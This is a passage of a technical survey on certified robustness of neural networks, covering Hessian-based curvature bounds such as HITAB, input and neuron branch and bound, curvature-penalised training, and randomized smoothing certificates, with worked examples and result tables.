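A curvature bound K has to cover the largest curvature anywhere in the region, even if the margin is almost linear near the input. The Hessian at the input can be computed exactly, so it is enough to bound how fast the Hessian changes away from the input. Entesari and Fazlyab use this idea to derive a bound in HITAB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds), and they tighten it by dividing the input region into smaller parts.

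### The cubic bound

Let T be a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian: the Hessians at any two points y and z differ by at most T‖y − z‖. For tanh, T = 2. Along a straight line from the input, the second derivative starts at its known value and falls by at most Tt over a distance t. Integrating twice gives

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ − (T/6)‖δ‖³,

where H is the Hessian at the input.

Certification requires the lowest value of the right-hand side over the whole region, which no general formula gives. The linear term is lowest in the direction opposite to the gradient and the quadratic term in the direction of the most negative curvature, so there can be several local minima. In an l2 ball, a numerical search can find the lowest one. When the length of the perturbation is fixed, the cubic term is constant, and the remaining task is to minimise a quadratic function on a sphere, a standard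 problem for which efficient solvers exist. In a box, minimising a non-convex quadratic function is NP-hard.

Entesari and Fazlyab found that tighter numerical solutions gained little for the extra computation. They use a split bound instead, which takes the worst case of each term separately. Let m be the margin, g the gradient norm and a the size of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue at the input (zero if it has none). Within distance r, the margin is at least

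m − gr − ½ar² − (T/6)r³.

The certified radius is the r at which this bound reaches zero. The split bound is loose when the gradient and Hessian terms have different worst directions. Suppose g = 2, the margin has no curvature along the gradient, and its only negative curvature, −1, is perpendicular to the gradient. Ignoring the cubic term, a step of length 1 can lower the margin by at most 2, but the split bound allows for a drop of 2.5.

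### When each bound is best

The bound from T is at least as good as the closed-form bound from K when

r ≤ 3(K − a) / T.

As given earlier, the bounds from K and L cross at r = 2(L − g)/K. The table shows how far each bound allows the margin to fall when g = 2, L = 5, K = 10, a = 1 and T = 90. The two crossovers are at r = 0.3 and r = 0.6.

| Distance r | From L | From K | From T |
|---|---|---|---|
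| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.62 |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 17.50 |

HITAB computes all three and keeps the tightest, which costs almost nothing extra because the bound from T already requires the other quantities.

For the tanh margin at t = 2, the Hessian doesn't help on its own. The crossover is at 0.95, and the bound from T certifies a radius of 1.31, compared with 1.49 from K. At distance t, the curvature is at most the smaller of a + Tt and K, and the slope is at most L. Applying the tightest of these limits at each distance before integrating certifies a radius of 1.64, more than any of the three bounds alone.

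### Computing T for a network

HITAB extends the compositional rule for K by one derivative. For two functions of one variable, with q inside p, the rule is

T of the composition ≤ T_p L_q³ + 3 K_p L_q K_q + L_p T_q.

For two tanh functions in a row, the bound is 5.8 and the true value is 4. The bound for a network has the same kinds of terms, with sums over the neurons of the previous layer.

The cube makes T more sensitive than K to steep layers. If the earlier layers have a slope limit of 10, the next layer's K is multiplied by 100 and its T by 1,000. Wei and colleagues find that even in networks with orthogonal weights, their bound on third derivatives grows with the square of the depth, while K grows linearly. A finite T also requires the activation's second derivative to have no jumps. ELU with α = 1 has a finite K but no finite T, because its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at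 zero.

### Branch and bound on the input

All these bounds get tighter in smaller regions. Branch and bound, which complete verifiers for ReLU networks apply to creases, can also divide the input region itself:

1. Start with a box that contains the region.
2. For each box, compute a proven lower bound on the margin from the values at its centre. The margin at the centre is itself an upper bound on the lowest margin in the box.
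3. Halve the box with the lowest bound, usually across its longest side, and repeat step 2 for the two halves.
4. Stop when the lowest proven bound is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest margin found at any centre.

When certifying a classifier, one can stop subdividing once every box has a positive lower bound, or once some centre inside the region has a margin of zero or less. If the region is an l2 ball, one can discard boxes that lie entirely outside it.

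Certifying a radius of 1.9 for the tanh margin at t = 2 requires checking the interval from 0.1 to 3.9. The bound from K fails when applied to the whole interval at once. Splitting the interval at t = 2 and applying the bound to each half gives a margin of at least 0.065 on the left and more on the right, which certifies the radius.

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues also reports success when the gap between its bounds falls below a tolerance, which they set to one millionth. This proves only that the function stays above minus one millionth. A robustness certificate should require a positive lower bound and otherwise report the input as undecided.

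To handle a box, HITAB rescales it to a cube and encloses the cube in a ball, an approximation that multiplies the Hessian term by the number of inputs, n. For a cube, this does not weaken the bound from T relative to the bound from K, but for a long, thin box it can make the bound from T the worse of the two, however small the box is. Halving the longest side at each subdivision avoids very thin boxes because the ratio of longest to shortest side never exceeds 2 or the starting ratio, whichever is larger.

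### Why this suits few inputs

Halving every side of a box halves the error of the Lipschitz bound and cuts the error of the bound from K to a quarter. Wei and colleagues use this to derive worst-case limits on the number of boxes. For n inputs, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the limit by 10ⁿ with the Lipschitz bound and by 10^(n/2) with the bound from K. With six inputs, these factors are a million and a thousand.

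Minimizing the cubic bound exactly would do better still, since halving r would cut the error to an eighth. The split bound generally doesn't achieve this, because the worst directions for its terms can differ, which leaves an error proportional to r². It replaces K with the smaller local value a, so it can need many fewer boxes, but the exponent doesn't improve.

For images, subdividing the input region produces too many boxes to be practical. Halving every side once produces 64 boxes for six inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072. Halving only one side shortens the diagonal of a six-dimensional cube by just 6%, and that of a 3,072-dimensional cube by about 0.01%.

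Wei and colleagues measured how the number of inputs affects the time needed to verify that Lyapunov functions are positive away from the origin. With two inputs, verification took 0.16 seconds using the Lipschitz bound alone and 0.31 seconds when the higher-order bounds were added. With four inputs, verification using the Lipschitz bound alone had not finished after four hours, while using both took 0.35 seconds. With eight inputs, using both took 9 seconds, but verifying the harder condition that the function decreases over time took 9.5 hours.

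### The drone controller

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on a simulated quadrotor drone with three state variables for position and three for velocity. The controller is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, trained to steer the drone around two spherical obstacles to a target. The task was to enclose every state the drone could reach over ten steps, or one second. The baseline, from *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, uses the better of the bounds from L and K. The last column gives the time per branch.

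| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time | Time per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Bounds from L and K | 908,000 | 320 s | 0.35 ms |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s | 0.91 ms |
| 0.001 | Bounds from L and K | 1,613,000 | 555 s | 0.34 ms |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s | 1.22 ms |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB needed 7.6 times fewer branches but took 2.6 times as long on each, so it was about three times as fast overall. At the tighter tolerance, it needed 3.7 times fewer branches and took 3.6 times as long on each, and the 24-second difference in total time is smaller than the variation between runs. HITAB's advantage in branches shrank at the tighter tolerance, even though smaller boxes should favour the Hessian. The quadratic error of the split bound may be part of the reason.

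The extra computation comes from finding a full Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for every box. With six inputs, the Hessian is a 6 × 6 matrix, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest power iteration or Lanczos iteration for larger problems, but both give estimates rather than proven bounds. In their experiments, they computed the eigenvalues directly. The code ran only on a CPU, and processing many boxes at once on a GPU might change the comparison.

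Better constants can save as much time as an extra derivative. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* reports an earlier test on the same drone at tolerance 0.01, where using the bounds from L and K instead of the Lipschitz bound alone cut the branches from 4.89 million to 0.93 million and the time from 679 to 386 seconds. Replacing LipLT with LipSDP, a slower but tighter way to bound Lipschitz constants, then halved both the branches and the time. LipSDP ran only once, for about 7 seconds, and added no time per branch. At tolerance 0.001, the switch to LipSDP reduced the time from 663 to 455 seconds, a larger saving than HITAB's. HITAB used LipLT, so it could probably benefit from the same change.

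### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

For smooth networks with image inputs, the practical alternative is to relax and split individual neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. Like CROWN, GenBaB encloses each neuron's activation between two straight lines. If the resulting bound on the margin is not positive, it splits one neuron's range in two and draws new lines on each part.

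For a tanh neuron whose input ranges from 0 to 2, the best lower line joins the two ends of the curve and is up to 0.28 below it. Splitting the range at 1 reduces the largest gap to 0.08. This doesn't use any derivative of the whole network, and the number of possible splits depends on the number of neurons, not the number of pixels.

Smooth activations have no obvious place to cut, as a ReLU does at zero, so GenBaB precomputes the cut that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines for each range in a grid of possible input ranges. This takes about a minute for tanh or sigmoid and is done once per network. Any cut gives a sound bound, so rounding to the nearest grid entry can only affect tightness. To choose which neuron to cut, GenBaB uses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each cut would improve the final result.

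Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They first removed images that CROWN could certify and images on which an attack succeeded, so the table covers 100 hard cases per network.

| Activation | Layers × neurons | Certified without splitting | Certified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
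| tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |

The gains are smaller for deeper and wider networks, where the initial bounds are looser. GenBaB also handles multiplication and division between neurons, so it covers attention. The curvature bounds in the previous section have no rule for attention. On a small one-layer vision transformer with six attention heads, GenBaB certified 72 of 92 hard images, compared with 3 without splitting.

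Entesari and Fazlyab did not compare HITAB with GenBaB. The closest evidence is from Wei and colleagues, who ran α,β-CROWN on their positivity checks. For networks with one hidden layer, their method was 7 times as fast as α,β-CROWN with four inputs (0.35 seconds against 2.6) and 18 times as fast with six. With eight inputs the times were close, at 9 and 11 seconds, although α,β-CROWN was allowed to skip a larger region around the origin.

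## Training networks to have low curvature, and what it costs

A network trained only for accuracy can have a curvature bound so large that it certifies nothing. For the closed-form certificate to reach a radius r, the margin at the input has to be at least

gr + ½Kr²,

where g is the norm of the margin's gradient there. For Singla and Feizi's four-layer sigmoid networks on MNIST, K averaged about 344,000 without a curvature penalty, so a radius of 0.5 would require a margin of about 43,000. With a small penalty, K averaged 10.2, and a margin of 1.3 + 0.5g is enough. The penalty made the networks less curved and the bound tighter: the largest curvature measured at test images fell from 87 to 1.7, and K was then only 6 times that figure.

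### Penalising the bound

The network needs a smooth activation such as sigmoid, tanh or softplus, because K is infinite at a crease. Training then minimises

cross-entropy loss + γK,

where γ is the penalty weight and K belongs to the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. Since K depends only on the weights, the penalty needs no second derivatives at the training images, and lowering it lowers the limit at every input.

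The formula for K contains spectral norms, which standard software could not differentiate when Singla and Feizi did this work. They used the fact that the derivative of a matrix's spectral norm is uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that the matrix stretches most and u is the direction of the stretched vector. Weights change little between training steps, so one step of power iteration from the previous u and v is enough to update both. This gives an estimate of the norm that is good enough for training but not for the final certificate.

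A network could also lower K by shrinking all its scores, without moving the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss discourages this because it rewards large margins. Rewarding the certified radius itself would remove any benefit from shrinking the scores, but computing a radius for every training image takes too long on large datasets, so Entesari and colleagues also penalise K in their experiments.

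Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT) combines the penalty with adversarial examples. It replaces each training image with the point the dual method returns when minimizing the margin within a chosen radius. This works only if K is small, because a large K keeps that point very close to the original image. Without the penalty (γ = 0), a four-layer sigmoid network trained on these examples classified 83.0% of test images correctly under a PGD attack, about the same as with standard training.

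The table shows the effect of each ingredient separately, again for four-layer sigmoid networks on MNIST at radius 0.5. The penalty, when used, has weight 0.01.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 98.8% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Penalty only | 97.4% | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| Penalty and adversarial examples (CRT) | 97.8% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

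Ordinary adversarial training gave the network that was hardest to attack, but the curvature certificate covered none of its images. The penalty alone raised accuracy under attack by 8 percentage points and certified accuracy by 90 percentage points. The attack results suggest that most of the certified gain came from robustness that the network already had but that the certificate could not prove before. Compared with PGD training, CRT lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and accuracy under attack by 1.6 points.

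### Choosing the penalty weight

The best weight for the curvature penalty depends on the radius. The curvature term ½Kr² is ten times as large at radius 1.58 as at radius 0.5, so a larger radius justifies a heavier penalty. On four-layer sigmoid networks, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.07 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 93.4% to 90.7%. On four-layer softplus networks, the same increase raised certified accuracy at radius 1.58 from 6% to 53%.

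These are Singla and Feizi's CRT results for softplus networks on MNIST at radius 1.58:

| Layers | Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 98.68% | 69.79% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98.26% | 14.21% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 97.82% | 50.72% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.43% | 57.78% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 97.80% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 97.09% | 29.64% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 96.33% | 44.44% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.60% | 53.19% |

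The paper's headline certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% are its best results for two, three and four layers, respectively. Clean accuracy falls from 98.68% to 95.60% across these networks, but the penalty weight changes along with depth. At a fixed weight of 0.01, going from two layers to four lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and certified accuracy by 64 points. With four layers, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.07 lowered clean accuracy by another 2.2 points. For three and four layers, certified accuracy was still rising at the largest weight tried, so larger weights may give better results.

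CRT was compared with COAP and CROWN-IBP, which train a network using bounds on the range of each neuron. At each depth, the better of the two certified about 45% of images, with clean accuracy between 88% and 90%. CRT's lead was smaller on MNIST at radius 0.5, where it was 3 to 4 points, and on Fashion-MNIST at radius 1.58, where it fell from 6 points with two layers to 1.5 with four. CRT's figures also cover only the runner-up class. If the other methods' figures cover all nine incorrect classes, as is usual, part of CRT's lead comes from the easier test.

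### Results on colour photographs

Entesari and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using their tighter bound on K as a penalty. The table compares this method with standard training, with CRM, which trains using a Lipschitz bound, and with SLL, a network made of 1-Lipschitz layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
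|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 8 layers | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | Penalty on K | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | Penalty on K | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
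| 1-Lipschitz, 4 layers | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 4 layers | SLL and penalty on K | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

On the convolutional network, the penalty gave higher clean and certified accuracy than CRM, but clean accuracy was 19 points lower than with standard training. The penalty did not lower clean accuracy on the fully connected network. Similarly, Singla and Feizi found that a penalty raised the clean accuracy of fully connected networks with three and four layers by about 2 points on CIFAR-10. Such networks overfit images easily, and the penalty probably reduces overfitting.

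The 1-Lipschitz network lost 4 points of clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy rose by 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 at the largest. The larger gain at the largest radius again fits a curvature term that grows with r².

Entesari and colleagues adjusted the penalty weight automatically during training. After each batch of images, they raised the weight if recent training accuracy was above a target and lowered it if accuracy was below, down to a minimum of 0.01. Their target for CIFAR-10 was 60%, and the first two networks ended with test accuracies of 61% and 62%. The loss of 19 points therefore partly reflects the chosen target and is not the smallest loss at which one could certify that network. An implementation of the rule needs a maximum in place of the minimum in the printed formula, which never lets the weight exceed 0.01.

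Larger 1-Lipschitz networks have since exceeded these figures. LipNeXt, whose certificate does not use K, certifies 43.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 without extra data.

### Lowering measured curvature without a proof

Other methods reduce the curvature measured at the training images. They apply to larger networks and often reduce accuracy less, but they provide no guarantee about the curvature between those images.

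CURE, from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, grew out of an observation about adversarial training. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples sharply reduced the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at test images. To see whether this could explain the added robustness, the paper treats the loss as exactly quadratic near the input. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the class, g the norm of the loss gradient and ν the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, with ν positive. The shortest successful perturbation is then at least

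(−g + √(g² + 2νc)) / ν

long. This is the closed-form radius again, with a measured ν in place of a proven K. An upper bound follows from moving along the eigenvector u that belongs to ν, which replaces g in the formula with the size of the gradient's component along u. Both bounds shrink as ν grows.

The two bounds are equal if the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, where 1 is perfect and two random directions would give about 0.02. For g = c = ν = 1, the lower bound is 0.73, and the upper bound falls from 1.05 to 0.78 as the alignment improves.

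CURE penalises the change in the loss gradient over a short step hz,

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss and z is the sign of each gradient entry, rescaled to length 1. Because the step has a finite length, the penalty can detect ReLU creases that the Hessian misses. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
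|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE gained most of the robustness of adversarial training with about 2 backward passes per step, where a strong attack needs around 10. Longer attacks on the WideResNet lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. These results make it unlikely that the network only appeared robust because its gradients were of little use to the attack.

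Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define normalised curvature as the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient, so rescaling the function does not change it. This ratio also matters for a certificate's tightness, which depends on Km/g², the product of K/g and the flat distance m/g.

To lower it, they change three parts of the network:

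- The activation is a centred softplus, log((1 + e^(αx))/2)/α. It returns 0 for an input of 0, so it does not drift upwards over many layers as softplus does. As α shrinks it approaches the straight line x/2, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. Training learns α for each layer and penalises large values.
- The linear and convolutional layers have a spectral norm of 1.
- The batch normalisation layers, which rescale each layer's values, have a learned limit on their slope, and training penalises the logarithm of that limit.

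On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the average normalised curvature of a ResNet-18's loss from 271 to 70 and left clean accuracy at about 77%. Combining it with a gradient penalty reduced the curvature to 25 and made the gradient about ten times more stable under small random noise.

If the margin's normalised curvature is proven never to exceed c, its slope grows by at most a factor of e^(cr) over a distance r. This certifies a radius of log(1 + cm/g)/c, where m is the margin and g is its slope at the input. For tanh, c is 2, and the radius at t = 2 is 1.67, compared with 1.49 from the global K. But a margin with a peak usually has no such limit, because the gradient is zero there and the Hessian is not. The layer-by-layer bound of Srinivas and colleagues does not account for this case. The function softplus(x) + softplus(−x) has zero slope and positive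 curvature at x = 0, although every layer in it has limited slope and curvature. They add a small constant to the gradient norm to avoid dividing by zero, but the resulting normalised curvature can still be far above their bound. The bound is useful for designing a penalty but should not be part of a certificate.

### Curvature or small gradients?

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* concludes that low curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks and is not a by-product. Its evidence is that CURE makes networks robust by penalising only curvature. But CURE may also shrink the gradient, which by itself would increase the flat distance. Srinivas and colleagues measured the gradient and curvature of the loss on the same ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 test images. The two attack columns give accuracy at l2 radii of 0.1 and 0.2.

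| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean | Attack, 0.1 | Attack, 0.2 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% | 100 |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 270 |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 350 |
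| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 500 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 500 |

Two methods cut normalised curvature to about a quarter but barely reduced the gradient, and neither raised accuracy under attack by more than about 2 points. All four methods that halved the gradient raised that accuracy by more than 20 points. The network trained with CURE had the same average gradient norm as the one trained with a gradient penalty and almost the same accuracy under attack, so CURE's success is weak evidence that lower curvature caused the improvement.

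Curvature still has an effect once the gradient is small. Adding the curvature penalty to the gradient penalty gained 0.8 points at radius 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* reports a similar pattern in a preliminary test. On MNIST, penalizing both the gradient and the Hessian did about as well as penalizing the gradient alone up to a radius of 4, and better beyond it. The combined penalty also did better on Fashion-MNIST. These results fit the expression gr + ½Kr², in which the gradient term is larger at small radii but the curvature term grows faster with the radius.

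Srinivas and colleagues go further and call low curvature necessary for robustness, but they prove only that low curvature and a small gradient are together sufficient to limit how much the loss can change. They argue that a small gradient can rise quickly nearby if the curvature is large, as it does for the tanh margin between t = 2 and the boundary. This is a real danger, but low curvature is not necessary in general, because the margin R − ‖x‖ has unlimited curvature near the centre of its ball, where inputs are furthest from the boundary.

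The certified results do not settle the question either, because the formula for K consists largely of weight norms, so penalizing K also lowers the limit on the slope. The cause matters less for a certificate based on K, however, because a small gradient alone does not prove robustness.

It also matters which inputs the penalty is applied to. In the same experiments, average gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, even in networks with a gradient penalty. Low norms on the training images are therefore poor evidence of low norms on new inputs. A global bound K avoids this problem because it holds for every input.

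### How curved the activation should be

K is proportional to h, the largest second derivative of the activation, so a small h is better for certification. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that adversarial training works better with a larger h. They trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three adversarial training methods, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an l∞ radius of 8/255. They used three related activations with an adjustable sharpness α, which were softplus (h = α/4), Swish, the input multiplied by a sigmoid (h = α/2), and a third with h = α.

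Accuracy under attack was highest for h between 4 and 10 in every setting. The curves for the three activations nearly coincided up to h = 15 when plotted against h, but differed widely when plotted against α. At h = 7, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 classified between 54.5% and 54.8% of images correctly under attack, depending on the activation. It reached 51.4% with ReLU and 51.7% with GELU, whose h is 0.8. Clean accuracy at h = 7 was also 1 to 2 points higher than with ReLU.

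Yu and colleagues give a different explanation for each side of the peak. Below 4, the activation is close to a straight line over the range of values that neurons take, and the networks fit the data less well even without attacks. Above 10, the loss becomes sharper as a function of the weights, which earlier work associates with poorer robustness on new images. Sharpness, measured from the diagonal of the weight Hessian, was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. But they measured it on networks trained without adversarial examples, and each setting had only one training run.

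The maximum second derivative, h, only partly explains accuracy under attack. ELU has h = 1 and reached only 43.1%, while ordinary Swish has h = 0.5 and reached 48.1%. The best range also depends on the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights before a softplus and halving those after it has exactly the same effect as doubling α. Networks with different α can therefore represent the same functions, and the best range describes the results of training from the usual starting weights.

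The study measured accuracy under attack but did not certify robustness. For the same weights, Singla and Feizi's bound on K is 28 times as large with a softplus of h = 7 as with the ordinary softplus, which has h = 0.25. A network meant for a curvature certificate should therefore start from the smaller value.

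## Randomized smoothing and the flat boundary as worst case

The curvature certificates described so far depend on constants computed from the network's weights, and for large networks those constants are too big to use or do not exist. Randomized smoothing avoids these constants by certifying a new classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. This smoothed classifier has a certified radius regardless of the base classifier's architecture or weights.

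Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard radius for Gaussian noise. Every input coordinate receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the vote share of the winning class, meaning the probability that the base classifier gives that class to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half,

certified radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

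where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A vote share of 0.84 certifies a radius of about σ, and a share of 0.5 certifies nothing.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies of the two inputs form two overlapping clouds of the same shape. At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

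exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance.

All we know about the base classifier is that the region it assigns to the winning class has probability p under the first cloud. The worst such region has the lowest possible probability under the second cloud, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratio. These are all the points on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. A region of any other shape with the same p replaces some of these points with points of higher ratio, so it keeps at least as many votes at x + δ. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.)

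The plane lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the vote share of this worst-case classifier is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half until the input reaches the plane. The certified radius is therefore the distance to the flat boundary that would produce the observed vote share.

In randomized smoothing, zero curvature is a proven worst case rather than an assumption about the network, so the smoothing radius, unlike the flat distance, is sound for every base classifier. It is exact for a linear classifier, because smoothing leaves that classifier's decisions unchanged. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any longer perturbation δ, there is a base classifier with the same vote share whose smoothed prediction changes.

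When there are several classes, the radius can use the runner-up's share p_B as well:

certified radius = ½σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The result can also be read as a slope certificate. The function σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it is a margin whose value equals the certified radius. This Lipschitz bound comes from the noise, whereas other methods derive theirs from the network's weights.

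### Sampling and its cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then estimate its share from 100,000 fresh ones. The stated radius is wrong with probability at most 0.1% per input.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence bound on p is 0.99993, which certifies only 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best smoothed ResNet-50 for a radius of 0.5 certified 49% of images and had 67% clean accuracy. The best for a radius of 1 certified 37% and had 57% clean accuracy. LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, but it does so without sampling.

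Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Smaller radii need fewer noisy copies of each image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified 56.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 with 2,000 copies each.

They also propose replacing the vote with a test that needs only one noisy copy, plus 50 copies to choose the label. They tune the test on unlabelled data so that, on average, it approves a changed prediction for at most a chosen share of future inputs, 5% in their ImageNet experiment. Because this guarantee is an average over many inputs and proves nothing about any particular image, the test's results are not comparable with certified accuracy.

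### What the certificate loses on a curved boundary

Suppose a base classifier in the plane is correct inside a disc of radius 1 around the input and wrong outside it, and the noise has σ = 0.5. A noisy copy stays inside the disc with probability 1 − e⁻² = 0.865, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.55.

We can find how far the smoothed classifier keeps its answer by moving the centre of the noise away from the centre of the disc and calculating the probability of landing inside it. This probability falls to one half at a distance of 0.857, so the certificate covers 64% of the smoothed classifier's true distance. It falls short because it must allow for a flat boundary with the same vote share, which lies closer to the input on one side, while the disc's boundary spreads the wrong votes over all directions.

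The same calculation works for a ball in more dimensions. In the table, σ stays at 0.5 and each ball has the radius that keeps the vote share at 0.865.

| Input dimensions | Distance to the base classifier's boundary | True distance for the smoothed classifier | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 5.38 | 2.03 | 0.55 |
| 3,072 | 28.1 | 4.67 | 0.55 |

In 3,072 dimensions, the ball's boundary is 28 times flatter than the disc's, yet the certified radius is only just over a tenth of the true distance. The noise typically has length σ√d, here 27.7, and over that distance even slight curvature matters. For a fixed vote share, the true distance for these balls grows roughly as the fourth root of the dimension, while the certified radius stays the same.

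The table also shows that smoothing can bring the boundary closer. The base classifier is robust to perturbations of size up to 28.1, and the smoothed one only up to 4.67. A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must also predict by majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

### Cones, wedges and several kinds of noise

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo et al., 2022) analyses sharp boundaries, using uniform noise on a ball of radius r and placing the input at the tip of a cone. The base classifier is wrong inside the cone and right outside it. The most damaging attack of length ε moves the input along the cone's axis.

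A certificate based on one vote share must assume that every point the noise ball leaves behind was classified correctly and that every newly covered point is misclassified. It therefore underestimates the vote share by the fraction of the ball that is newly covered and lies outside the cone. This gap is zero when the angle between the cone's axis and its side is arccos(ε/2r), which is close to a right angle for small attacks. The gap grows steadily as the cone narrows. The same holds for a wedge, where two flat pieces of boundary meet at an edge.

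In the limit, the cone becomes a needle with zero volume. The base classifier is then right almost everywhere and the true vote share stays at 1, but the certificate guarantees only a vote share equal to the fraction of the noise ball that still overlaps its original position after the attack moves it. If the attack moves the input by one-twentieth of the noise radius, the overlap is 97% in two dimensions and 17% in 3,072, and it tends to zero as the dimension grows.

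That limit holds only when r is fixed. If r grows as σ√d, as the typical length of Gaussian noise does, the overlap for an attack of length σ levels off at about 62%. The loss measured as a distance can still be large, as it is for the balls in the table.

Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for such losses in trained networks. With uniform noise, if a slight increase in the noise radius raises the vote share, the boundary cannot be the worst case. On CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when the radius increased by 0.05. This is weak evidence of curvature, because sampling error alone would produce a rise for up to half the images if the two true shares were almost equal.

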